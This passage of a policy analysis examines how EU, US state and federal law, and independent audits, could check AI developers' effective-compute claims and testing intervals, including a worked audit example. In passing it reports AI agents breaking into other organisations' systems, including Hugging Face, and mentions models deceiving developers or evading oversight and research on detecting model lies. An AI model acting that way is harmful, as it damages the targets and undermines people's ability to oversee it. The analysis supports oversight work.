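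Anthropic's old policy also distinguished preliminary from comprehensive assessments, but it required a comprehensive one after a 4x gain in effective compute. Under the Code, a compute trigger leads only to the lighter kind of assessment, and the developer decides whether to set a number and what it should be. The third draft, from March 2025, appears to have been more specific, giving every two- to fourfold increase in effective compute as one example of a suitable milestone. That range matches the intervals OpenAI and Anthropic had set for themselves, but the final Code doesn't specify any multiple.

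Signatories must give the AI Office an unredacted copy of the framework. They also send a Model Report for each model. The report describes how they developed the model and how it differs from their others, gives the evaluation results, and explains why they consider the remaining risk acceptable. They must update the report for their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when the model hasn't changed.

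The Model Report should also cover developments that change the wider picture of risk. The Code's examples include scaling laws that suggest new ways of improving models, and architectures that use computation substantially more efficiently. This is the closest the Code comes to requiring an algorithmic multiplier, but a developer could probably comply with a paragraph of description that omits the factor by which efficiency improved.

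The Code sets no multiple, but it could make a developer's own multiple enforceable. The AI Office monitors whether signatories keep to the Code. If a developer wrote a 4x trigger into its framework and then ignored it, the Office could treat the lapse as evidence that the company had breached its legal duty to assess risk. Anthropic's 4x clause had no comparable legal backing when the company adopted it in 2024. However, a cautious legal department would now advise against putting a precise number in the framework, and the Code allows the developer to use dates instead.

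### Whether the Office could obtain a multiplier or a scaling curve

The Office can demand more than these routine reports. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, an analysis by the legal publication Lawfare, describes three escalating powers, the first of which is to request information. Under Article 91, the Commission may ask for the documentation that a developer already keeps, or for "any additional information that is necessary for the purpose of assessing compliance". The Commission would have to use the second provision to request an algorithmic multiplier or a baseline's scaling curve.

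If a signatory decides not to reassess a model because it is only 3.2x above the last one it tested, the multiplier or the curve is the evidence for that decision. Nobody can judge whether the company assessed risk properly without seeing that evidence, so "necessary" seems a fair description of it. The Commission also treats this kind of material as ordinary evidence elsewhere. When a developer argues that a model over 10²⁵ FLOP shouldn't count as a systemic risk, the Commission tells it in the guidelines to submit actual or forecast test results, "for example based on scaling analyses", and strongly advises it to describe its training techniques.

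Annex XI of the Act requires the technical documentation to include the main design choices in training and the reasons for them. If a developer changed its training recipe because experiments showed a threefold gain in efficiency, those experiments are the reason for the change and belong in the documentation. The developer can't refuse on grounds of confidentiality, since the Act expressly provides for developers to hand over trade secrets and for officials to protect them.

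A developer's lawyers would reply that "necessary" means necessary for assessing compliance with the Act, and that no duty in the Act depends on effective compute. The Commission must state the legal basis and purpose of each request. If the developer schedules its tests by date and never mentions effective compute, officials would struggle to explain which duty the multiplier helps them assess. The Commission could also use the multiplier to revise the 10²⁵ threshold as algorithms improve, but that is a reason to study the industry, and Article 91 concerns whether one company has complied. The examples in the guidelines also support such a request less than they appear to, because they concern developers seeking an exemption, who must prove their case.

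Article 91 covers information and documents. If a developer has no scaling curve, the Commission probably could not use the article to make it train a series of smaller models to produce one. The baseline model may also fall outside the Act, because the definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research and development before they go on the market. The Commission counts a model as on the market if a company uses it in internal processes that are essential to a service for customers, but a purely experimental baseline would probably not qualify.

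The Office has a stronger case when the developer has relied on effective compute in its framework, its Model Report or an answer to an earlier question. This covers most situations in which anyone would want to check a claim, because the developer must first have made one. Otherwise, the Office would do better to ask for training compute and test results, which the Act plainly covers, and estimate K itself.

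### Evaluations and fines

If a developer's answers are insufficient, Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate the model after consulting the European AI Board, which represents the member states. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation, and it can request access to the model through the developer's programming interface or by other means, including source code. The Office can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risk, even if it doesn't suspect the developer of breaking a rule.

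An implementing regulation, available on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, covers the details of access and the use of outside experts. According to the law firm CMS, the draft allowed the Commission to require access to model weights and the infrastructure the model runs on. An examiner with the weights could count the parameters and check the figure in the developer's documentation.

An evaluation would supply only part of the performance form of K. Experts could score the new model and the baseline on the same tests, including tests for dangerous capabilities that outsiders can't safely run, but they would still need the curve to convert the gap between the scores into a multiple of compute. If the worry is that a company skipped a test, they might not need K at all, because the Office can run that test.

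Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can do so if the developer intentionally or negligently breaks the Act, refuses access to a model, or supplies "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information". The Act doesn't punish a company simply for missing an interval it set for itself, but the Commission can fine it for giving a false answer about that interval.

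This applies to two of the three faults a checker might find. A figure that was wrong by the developer's own method would be incorrect information. A developer that reported the most favourable figure and omitted equally good alternatives would be taking a serious risk, because its answer might well be incomplete or misleading. The third fault, a promise too vague to break, may not involve a false answer that could be punished.

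For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the largest possible fine is €600 million. If skipping an assessment were worth €50 million, that fine would deter a company that thought it had more than a one-in-twelve chance of paying it. Actual fines may be much lower, since the Commission must consider how serious the offence was and how long it lasted, and the company can appeal to the Court of Justice.

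The Commission can also order a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. In Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam predicts that corrective orders will outnumber large fines in the first year. He argues that an order to stop using a system until the company can prove compliance may do more damage than a fine. This seems right for a developer that earns most of its money from its newest model.

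### The first months of enforcement

The European Commission calls technical dialogues with developers its "first tool of choice" and reserves formal powers for cases where dialogue isn't enough (*The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, on the Commission's help site). These dialogues began in 2025, so the Office may already have a good deal of information that it has never formally demanded.

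The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within a month of gaining the power to enforce the rules, probably on 24 August 2026. That date comes from *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers in the EU. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, but that was a Saturday, and Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* had already reported the requests on 26 August.

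In October, Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, described two groups of requests. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* reports that one, on safety, went to about ten companies with the most advanced models, and the other, on copyright and training data, went to about 20 companies. Mondaq puts the second group at more than 30, which is probably the total for both. Recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026).

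The safety requests covered security, independent evaluations by outside experts, and the monitoring of models after release. The Commission also sent the companies guidance on how an outside evaluation should work. Neither Virkkunen's description nor Mondaq's mentions training compute, algorithmic multipliers or the spacing of tests. This is understandable, because the requests followed a summer in which AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems, and the Office would have learned very little about how that happened from a company's effective compute.

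Mätzler notes that the requests were titled "Simple request for information". Despite the title, the recipients would have been unwise to treat a reply as optional. Mondaq explains that a company needn't answer a simple request about certain AI systems that the Office supervises directly, though the Commission can fine it for a false answer. Article 91, which governs general-purpose models, makes no such exception. The developer "shall supply" the information, and the Commission can fine it for failing to do so.

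On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told developers to get their models under control and mentioned the power to recall them. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that the Commission had not publicly raised a recall over specific incidents before. As of early December, the Commission doesn't appear to have fined a developer or opened a formal evaluation of a model. Its powers over compute records are therefore untested, and no court has considered how far "any additional information" extends.

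### What the public would learn

The Office may learn a developer's training compute without the public finding out. Article 78, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 78 Confidentiality*, requires everyone who helps apply the Act to protect trade secrets, confidential business information and source code. Recital 167, in the European Commission's online text, states the same principle and also mentions public and national security. A FLOP total for an unreleased model would almost certainly be protected, and so would a multiplier.

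Margoni and King (2026), in *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act*, see this as a deliberate design that gives sensitive information to smaller audiences in confidence. The design answers most of the developers' case for secrecy, because their rivals don't see the figures and have to report their own.

The public gets much less information than the AI Office. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, subject to trade secret protection. A listed model has probably passed 10²⁵ FLOP, but it could have taken the same compute as another listed model or a hundred times as much. Developers must also publish a summary of their training content, which covers data rather than compute. Signatories of the Code publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only when necessary to assess or reduce risk, and they can remove sensitive commercial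 information.

| Input for checking K | Can the AI Office obtain it? | Does the public see it? |
|---|---|---|
| New model's training compute | Yes, to within 30% | No |
| Baseline's training compute | Yes, but for older models perhaps not until August 2027 | No |
| Algorithmic multiplier | Probably, if the developer relies on it | No |
| Baseline's scaling curve | Probably, if it exists and the developer relies on it | No |
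| Results of dangerous-capability tests | Yes | In summary |
| Trigger points for lighter tests | Yes, from signatories of the Code | In summary, if at all |

Confidentiality covers a company's figures more clearly than it covers conclusions about them. The Office could probably announce that a company had missed an assessment without revealing how much compute it had used, and Mondaq expects the Office to publicise some enforcement measures. But none of these articles requires the Office to announce that it has checked a company's figures and found them correct. If it says nothing, the public can't tell whether it found the figures correct or never checked them.

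Some outsiders can also prompt the Office to investigate more easily than others. The public complaints tool doesn't cover the duties of general-purpose model developers, as Help Net Security points out, so a researcher who suspected a missed assessment couldn't use it. A company that builds products on someone else's model can complain through a separate channel, described in the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), but it has to give reasons and usually knows no more about the model's compute than anyone else.

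The most useful route is the Office's whistleblower tool, which lets people with inside knowledge of a developer report anonymously and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. An employee who isn't free to publish the figures behind a missed assessment can still tell the Office which records to ask for, and the Commission can request them under Article 91.

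## What American laws require developers to report or have audited

California has passed SB 53, New York the RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315, all of which cover the most advanced AI models. Unlike the EU's rules, none of these laws requires developers to report a model's training compute. Compute only determines which models the laws cover. The threshold in all three is 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's, and developers work out for themselves whether a model has passed it.

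None of the three laws sets an assessment interval, but a developer's own interval can become legally binding. A "large frontier developer", one that trains a frontier model and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, must publish a safety framework and comply with it. If that framework contained a 4x interval, skipping the assessment would be unlawful.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
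|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with framework and audit duties from 2028 |
| Must developers report training compute? | No | No, but officials may be able to add this | No |
| Must large developers follow their own frameworks? | Yes | Yes | Yes, from 2028 |
| Ban on false statements | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
| Whistleblower section | Yes | No | Yes |
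| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, usually called SB 53, became law on 29 September 2025. Its text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification toward the 10²⁶ total. Unlike the European Commission, the legislature gave no margin of error and no rule on compute used to generate training data.

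Outsiders can't always tell whether the law covers a model. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used about 10²⁶ FLOP, which is the law's threshold. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions, aiming for ones that are "verifiable by parties other than the frontier developer". This could eventually produce a threshold that outsiders can check, but knowing whether a model is above or below 10²⁶ FLOP doesn't show its ratio to a baseline.

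When a large developer releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must publish a transparency report. The report gives the release date, intended uses and other basic facts, and summarises the risk assessments the developer carried out under its framework. The report needn't give the training compute, the baseline or the date an assessment ended. A reader might notice that a released model had no assessment, but couldn't tell that it had passed the 4x mark months earlier, while the company was using it internally.

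Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. A developer that did no assessment would have nothing to summarise. The summaries are also exempt from public records requests.

Developers must report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days, but a missed assessment wouldn't be one. The definition covers only certain kinds of death, injury and catastrophic harm, and models that dangerously deceive their developer outside a test. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, point out that even the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents did not trigger mandatory reporting.

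A developer can also change its framework without anyone's approval, though SB 53 requires it to publish any material modification, with a justification, within 30 days. A developer about to pass 4x could raise its limit to 8x. The public would at least learn of the change, and the Attorney General could argue that the old limit applied until the developer published the new one.

SB 53 and Anthropic's 4x clause were in force together for less than eight weeks, from 1 January to 24 February 2026. Even then, the clause was enforceable under SB 53 only if it was in the framework Anthropic had published to comply with the law. A company can keep its voluntary policy in a separate document, as OpenAI does.

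Only the Attorney General can sue, and a court can impose at most $1 million per violation. An analysis by the California Legislature shows that lawmakers cut this from $10 million. In the earlier example, skipping an assessment was worth $50 million to the developer. A $1 million penalty therefore wouldn't deter it even if it were certain to pay, though the publicity from a lawsuit might.

### Proving a statement about an interval false

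SB 53 forbids developers to make "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. For large developers, the ban also covers statements about their compliance with their own frameworks. Imagine that one publishes this claim: "Our new model has 3.5x the effective compute of its baseline, so our framework did not require a comprehensive assessment." To win a case over it, the Attorney General would need to establish that:

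1. SB 53 covers the developer and the model.
2. The claim was false or misleading.
3. The error was material.
4. The exception for statements made in good faith and "reasonable under the circumstances" doesn't apply.

Proving the first point may already require the developer's records, because the model must have taken more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Proving the second requires everything that goes into K. If the correct figure by the company's own method was 4.4x, the claim was false.

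If the correct figure were 3.8x, the claim would also be false, but no assessment would have been due. A court might well decide that such an error wasn't material, a term SB 53 doesn't define.

The exception protects a statement only if it meets both conditions, so an honest mistake may still be unlawful if it was careless. A favourable choice of method would be harder to prosecute. If a company reported only 3.4x when an equally good exponent gave 4.3x, it could defend its number, and the Attorney General could argue that leaving out the higher one was misleading. The outcome would probably depend on internal messages showing whether staff chose the exponent before or after they saw the results. SB 53 doesn't specify who has to prove good faith.

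The Attorney General would often do better to ignore the statement and sue the developer for failing to comply with its framework. The good-faith exception doesn't apply to that violation. The Attorney General would only have to show that the framework required an assessment at 4x, that the model had passed 4x and that the developer hadn't done the assessment. Proving that the model had passed 4x would still require the compute records or the scaling curve, and the framework would have to be clear about how to measure K.

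SB 53 gives the Attorney General no special power to demand these records. Investigators would have to rely on their general powers and, after suing, on the court's power to order disclosure. If a developer redacts part of a published document, it must keep the full version for five years, but SB 53 doesn't require it to keep training logs or scaling curves.

The first suspicion of a violation is most likely to come from an employee. SB 53 protects "covered employees" who report a violation to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Someone who runs dangerous-capability tests probably qualifies and would know if a test was missing. The engineer who knows the training compute may not qualify, although California's general whistleblower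 law still protects other employees who report violations.

Lawmakers removed contractors from the whistleblower protections in California's SB 53, which leaves outside testers more exposed to retaliation. The protections also don't cover disclosures to journalists. From 2027, California's Attorney General must publish a yearly summary of covered employees' reports, but it will be anonymous and aggregated, so the public may not learn which company a report concerned.

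### New York's RAISE Act

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* follows California's law closely. The governor signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026). New York requires large developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each topic in their frameworks, while California requires only a description of their approach. New York's wording might help officials object to a framework that promised tests at unspecified "appropriate" times, but a developer could still describe in detail a process that leaves everything to its own judgment.

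The more important difference is that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write regulations. The office may consider further reporting or publication requirements if they would promote safety and transparency. The law's examples include follow-up information after a safety incident and copies of frameworks, but the list is open-ended. Without a new statute, the office could try to require developers to disclose each model's training compute, its baseline and the date of its last comprehensive assessment.

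Developers would probably object that a compute figure is nothing like the examples. They might be right about the multiplier, which they guard closely and which has no obvious counterpart on the list. A requirement to report assessment dates would be much easier to defend. Of the three state laws, this one gives officials the clearest way to get the missing information.

### Illinois and the annual audit

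Illinois is the only one of the three states that requires large developers to hire an independent auditor. The state's House of Representatives passed the law by 110 votes to none (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), or on 7 July, according to *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (Latham & Watkins, 2026).

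California also considered requiring audits. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 53*, an analysis of an earlier version of the bill, describes yearly audits that would not have begun until 2030, to give the auditing industry time to grow. The legislature left them out of the final law.

Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor checks whether the developer has complied with Section 10. That section contains the duty to follow the framework, the rules on transparency reports and the ban on false statements. It doesn't mention compute records. The developer must give the auditor "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, so access to compute records depends on what the developer has promised or claimed:

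- If its framework contains a 4x interval, the auditor can't judge compliance without K and the records behind it.
- If the framework has no interval but the developer has publicly claimed that a model was at 3.5x, the ban on false statements gives the auditor a good reason to check the figure.
- If the developer has done neither, the auditor may need a model's compute total to confirm that it passed 10²⁶ operations, but has no reason to compare it with a baseline.

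The developer can insist that the auditor work on its premises, and can forbid copying or note-taking. These restrictions would hardly hinder an auditor checking whether a test report exists, but they would make it much harder to recalculate K, which might require refitting a curve to dozens of training runs. However, neither side is allowed to have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result.

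The auditor's report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied" and describe any material deviations. The report might omit a three-day delay like the one Anthropic disclosed in 2024, but it should include a missed comprehensive assessment. The auditor must also describe the audit's methods and the kind of information it examined, so readers could learn that the auditor had seen compute records without learning the figures. The developer has 30 days to publish a redacted copy, and the copy it sends the Attorney General is redacted too.

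The duties to follow a framework and to hire an auditor both begin on 1 January 2028. An auditor who started work that month would have almost no record of compliance to examine, so the first informative reports may not appear until late 2028 or 2029. A developer that missed an interval in 2027 would not breach the Illinois framework duty.

California has begun to regulate AI auditors. On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405. According to CIO Dive, SB 813 sets out how independent verification organisations can assess whether AI systems comply with state law, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence and integrity. These laws could make an auditor's attestation about effective compute more credible, because readers would know the auditor had met a public standard. But SB 53 still doesn't require developers to hire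 an auditor, and CIO Dive doesn't mention any new right to see compute records.

### Federal rules

The federal government once came closer than any state to collecting compute figures. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 directed the Commerce Department to require reports from companies that trained, or planned to train, models using more than 10²⁶ operations. The companies also had to report safety test results, and owners of very large computing clusters had to report their clusters' computing power. In September 2024, the department proposed a regulation requiring quarterly reports from companies.

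President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the department had finished the regulation. If the order had survived, officials might have been able to compare the training compute of successive models. They would probably still have lacked the algorithmic multiplier, since the order covered the size of training runs and not how efficiently companies used the compute.

No federal law has replaced it. The FRONTIER Act, which House members introduced as H.R. 9925 in July 2026, is still a bill. On 25 November, Goyal and colleagues also described federal audit requirements for AI developers as proposals.

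A federal law could add to the state laws or weaken them. SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law overrides it. Illinois would let developers comply with a federal standard instead of its own law, but only if that standard also required equivalent independent audits.

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, so a company could withhold its compute records from the auditor without breaking the law. But if the company then announced that the auditor had checked them, it could violate California's ban on false statements about how it manages catastrophic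 risk.

### A framework without an interval

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is a good test of what these laws can enforce. It is the company's framework under SB 53 and the public summary of the framework it keeps under the EU's Code of Practice. It contains no compute-based interval and doesn't mention effective compute. Its only reference to compute is a remark that it depends on legal compute thresholds, unlike OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

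OpenAI ties its tests and reviews to other events:

| Event | OpenAI's commitment | Evidence needed to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment of a covered model | It evaluates the model first | Dates of the tests and the deployment |
| A model covered by EU law no longer seems acceptably safe | It assesses the risks and updates the Model Report as appropriate | What OpenAI knew, and when |
| Six months pass | It decides whether to update the Model Report for its most capable models | A record of the decision |
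| "Appropriate trigger points" | It "may" run lighter evaluations | None, because the tests are optional |

The commitment to test before deployment is definite, and the Attorney General could enforce it by comparing two dates. The six-month commitment is weaker because OpenAI promises only to make a decision. It needn't update the report if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed, if a more capable model is less than a month away, or if the model is similarly safe or safer under the Code. Checking either commitment doesn't require K.

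This matters most for models that stay inside the company. Suppose OpenAI trained a model to 8x the effective compute of the last one it had fully tested, used it internally for five months, and tested it a week before release. Under its 2023 interval, usually cited as 2x, OpenAI would have had to assess the model at 2x, 4x and 8x. The Attorney General would struggle to identify a broken promise under the current framework, which covers internal use only "in some cases", in connection with the risk that a model evades oversight.

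OpenAI's November 2026 account of its practice describes a safety review before a model moves into internal use. Because that account is separate from the framework, SB 53's duty to comply with the framework may not cover it, but the ban on false statements would apply if the description were untrue. The duty may also not cover promises that OpenAI makes only in its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI writes that the two frameworks "together describe" its practices, so the Attorney General could argue that both are binding, but no court has tested that argument.

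The version of the framework that OpenAI gives the EU AI Office could contain a numerical trigger that the public summary omits. The Office could then ask whether OpenAI had followed the trigger, while California officials might not know it existed.

SB 53 doesn't require a testing interval, so OpenAI isn't evading the law by leaving one out. Testing every covered model before deployment may protect customers better than testing at fixed multiples of effective compute, since under a 4x rule a model at 3.9x could reach the public without a comprehensive assessment. But the framework sets no definite point at which OpenAI must test a model that it keeps improving but doesn't release.

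The Illinois audits wouldn't fill that gap. An auditor working from OpenAI's current framework in 2028 would examine test dates, internal controls and the six-month decisions. OpenAI could receive a clean report without the auditor comparing the compute of two models. For an audit to cover progress between releases, a legislature would have to require every framework to specify a measurable trigger for new tests, based on compute, test scores or time.

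## Independent audits of compute records

In an audit of compute records, an independent party examines a developer's private training records and reports whether the developer's claim is true. If a developer claimed that a new model had 3.5x the effective compute of its baseline, the auditor would examine the logs, test scores and experiments behind that number. The public would learn the auditor's conclusion, and the developer could keep most of the figures secret.

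Several other checks resemble an audit but couldn't settle an effective-compute claim. Model evaluations measure what a model can do. Testers might establish that a model can't help anyone make a weapon and still not know how much compute went into it. An expert who comments on a company's report judges its reasoning. METR (2026) did this in May, when it reviewed one section of Anthropic's February Risk Report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, METR thought that a survey about the use of Anthropic's models provided little evidence about the overall risk. A reviewer can reach such a verdict without recalculating anything from the company's records.

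An attestation is a signed statement that a claim holds. A developer that signs one takes on some legal and reputational risk but gives readers no independent evidence. Anthropic's statement in August 2025 that Claude Opus 4.1 met neither condition for a full assessment was close to a developer-signed attestation. An auditor can also sign an attestation, and its reliability then depends on the quality of the audit.

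### A proposal for four levels of audit

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed proposal, in which independent auditors would verify leading developers' claims about safety and security and judge their practices against relevant standards. It gives a training compute figure as an example of something an auditor might verify. Because more thorough audits cost more, it proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much the auditor took on trust.

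| Level | What the auditor sees | What the auditor could find out about compute | Rough cost | When feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Several versions of a model, key staff, the company's own statements about training | Very little | $300,000 to $600,000 | Now |
| AAL-2 | Samples of training logs, records of how the company allocated its compute, staff from several teams | Careless or inconsistent records in the samples | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
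| AAL-3 | Detailed logs and a full account of compute use, over several years | Major training runs that the company hadn't disclosed | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4 | Tamper-evident records from all the company's infrastructure, with surprise inspections | Even fairly small hidden runs | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

The costs are rough estimates, and the dates for the top two levels assume that large investments begin soon. AAL-4 depends on hardware-based proof of what chips have done.

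For a compute-based interval, the biggest difference is between AAL-2 and AAL-3. Suppose a developer says "our model is at 3.5x, so no assessment is due." An AAL-2 auditor could test the 3.5x figure quite well. But no assessment is due only if no other model has passed 4x, including models used only internally. An AAL-2 auditor couldn't rule out a training run that nobody had mentioned, because they assume that the samples are representative and that the company isn't deceiving anyone.

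Brundage and colleagues call it an abstraction error when an auditor is right about the thing examined but wrong about the company. They also acknowledge that full compute accounting, tracking a company's computing power to confirm how it was used, is technically difficult. At the lower levels, they expect auditors to take claims about compute use largely on trust.

One proposal is for companies to protect their secrets by controlling how auditors work instead of withholding records. Auditors could work on the company's premises or on monitored devices. A "clean team", as used in company mergers, could handle the most sensitive figures and stay out of any decision where that knowledge would create a conflict of interest. If a company still refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should make the assumption least favorable to the company. For example, if a developer wouldn't release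 two weeks of cluster logs, the auditor could assume the cluster was used for training throughout those weeks.

To keep auditors independent, the proposal would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit, and payment wouldn't depend on the findings. People moving between a developer and an auditing firm would have to wait out a cooling-off period. The proposal also calls for progress by the end of 2026 on ways to pay auditors without relying on the company they audit.

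### Whether auditors can trade one resource for another

Auditors may not get all the access they want. Goyal and colleagues tested whether auditors could make up for this with more queries to the model ("data") and a larger detection program of their own ("compute"). They simulated audits with three different aims: measuring how differently a simple classifier treated two groups of people, catching developers who had swapped a model's real answer for another, and detecting lies told by four large language models.

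The best mix of queries, compute and access depended on the task. Queries and compute mattered most for measuring unfair treatment, while access to the model's internals was decisive for catching swapped answers. For detecting lies, the first hidden layer visible to the auditor was crucial, and queries and compute helped only modestly. An auditor could therefore sometimes accept less access in exchange for more queries or compute.

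None of the three simulations involved training records, and extra queries probably couldn't replace those records in checking an effective-compute claim. An auditor with unlimited queries could measure two models' scores very precisely but wouldn't learn the baseline's training compute or its scaling curve. The experiment with swapped answers is the most relevant because it involved a developer who might cheat. It gives some reason to ask for raw logs instead of the company's summary, though results from small classifiers are weak evidence about company accounts.

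### A worked audit of one claim

Suppose a developer's framework requires a comprehensive assessment each time effective compute grows 4x. Training model A took 10²⁶ FLOP, and the model had a comprehensive assessment. The developer says that training model B took 1.75 × 10²⁶ FLOP with methods twice as efficient, so K, the ratio of B's effective compute to A's, is 1.75 × 2 = 3.5 and no assessment is due.

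Before opening any records, the auditor gets a written description of the developer's method for measuring K and lists the reasonable alternatives to it. Brundage and colleagues recommend registering an evaluation's questions and criteria in advance, so that nobody can adjust them to suit the results.

The auditor first matches cluster logs and bills to training runs. The logs show that 50,000 chips trained model B for 101 days, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. This comes to 1.75 × 10²⁶ FLOP, as the developer claimed, and to 121 million chip-hours. But the cloud provider billed the developer for 150 million chip-hours on the same cluster, so the auditor has to account for the other 29 million, which may have gone to experiments, another model or idle time. If they went to further training of model B, its total was 2.16 × 10²⁶ FLOP and K was 4.3. A company that owns its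 chips gets no such bill, so the auditor would have to use electricity records and the logs of the software that assigns jobs to chips.

The auditor repeats the count for model A and checks the model's assessment report to confirm that it is the right baseline. A digital fingerprint of the tested file would show whether testers examined the final version. The auditor also needs a list of every large model trained since then, because one of them may have passed 4x.

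If the framework defines K by performance, the auditor reruns the scaling fit. Suppose model B's reducible loss is 6.1% below model A's. The developer fitted its curve to 12 training runs and got an exponent of 0.05, so K is 3.5. But the logs contain 15 runs that used model A's recipe. Including the other three lowers the exponent to 0.044 and raises K to 4.2. The developer may have had a good reason to leave them out, such as faulty hardware. The auditor would ask when staff decided to exclude them, and whether the same fault affected any of the runs they kept.

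The experiments behind the algorithmic multiplier are harder to check. Suppose the developer found that its old recipe needed 10²³ FLOP to reach a score that the new one reached with half as much. An auditor could repeat both runs on 1,000 chips in a little over four days, for about $210,000 if a chip costs $2 an hour. But these runs were about a thousandth of the size of model A's training run. To test the multiplier at model B's level of performance, the auditor would have to train a model with the old recipe using 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, twice what model B took. Realistically, the auditor can only check whether the multiplier changed between the smallest and largest experiments, and widen the range for K if it did.

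Finally, the auditor compares the dates. If the missing 29 million chip-hours did go into model B, the cluster trained it for 125 days, and model B passed 4x on day 116, assuming a steady rate. If the company had comprehensively tested model B anyway and finished by day 140, it would have met a one-month deadline for the assessment, even though its 3.5x figure was false.

Only parts of this procedure come from a published proposal. The others follow from the definition of K.

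| Step | Taken from Brundage and colleagues | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Match logs and bills to training runs | Sampling training logs and examining compute allocation records | Comparing them with bills |
| Confirm the baseline | Nothing specific | The whole step |
| Rerun the scaling fit | Nothing specific | The whole step |
| Inspect the experiments behind the multiplier | Nothing specific | The whole step |
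| Compare the dates | Examining decision records and repeating a sample of the company's tests | Working out when the model passed 4x |

The claim is correct by the developer's own method if the missing chip-hours went to another project and the three excluded runs did fail. It is false if the missing chip-hours went into model B. If the records are too incomplete to tell, the auditor should report that no conclusion was possible, because readers would otherwise take silence as approval.

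### What the auditor could publish

A developer that opens its records to an auditor can still limit what goes into the public report. Publishing more detail lets readers check more for themselves, but it also lets rivals learn more.

| Published result | What a reader can still check | What rivals learn |
|---|---|---|
| Exact figures: both compute totals, the multiplier and K | The arithmetic, and each total against outside estimates | The size of both training runs and the gain in efficiency |
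| K alone: 3.5x | Whether it is under the limit and roughly fits public test scores | The company's overall progress, and perhaps the multiplier |
| A range: 3x to 4x | Whether the whole range is within the limit, and any large conflict with test scores | The company's approximate progress |
| Pass or fail: below 4x | Only a glaring conflict with test scores | Almost nothing |

Even if a developer publishes only K, rivals may be able to estimate the multiplier. If K is 3.5 and a rival infers from chip purchases that training compute grew by 1.5x to 2x, it could divide 3.5 by those numbers and put the multiplier between 1.75 and 2.3. Publishing a range for K would make this harder, but a range that crosses the limit, such as 2x to 5x, wouldn't show readers whether K is above or below it.

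The less revealing formats also make it harder to track effective compute across a series of models. Readers could multiply two published values of K to get the total increase, but two passes, each measured against the previous model, would allow up to 16x. A pass-or-fail result is therefore useful only if the auditor measures the increase from the last model to have had a comprehensive assessment, and names that model.

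An auditor can strengthen a pass mark without revealing any numbers by attesting that K was below 4x "under every method we considered reasonable". Readers would then know that the result didn't depend on a convenient choice of exponent.

METR's November 2026 study of the pace of AI research at Anthropic is a real example of a published range. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with a range of 1.3x to 3x, and Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat, Sam McCandlish of Anthropic accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster.

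### Reviews that Anthropic already commissions

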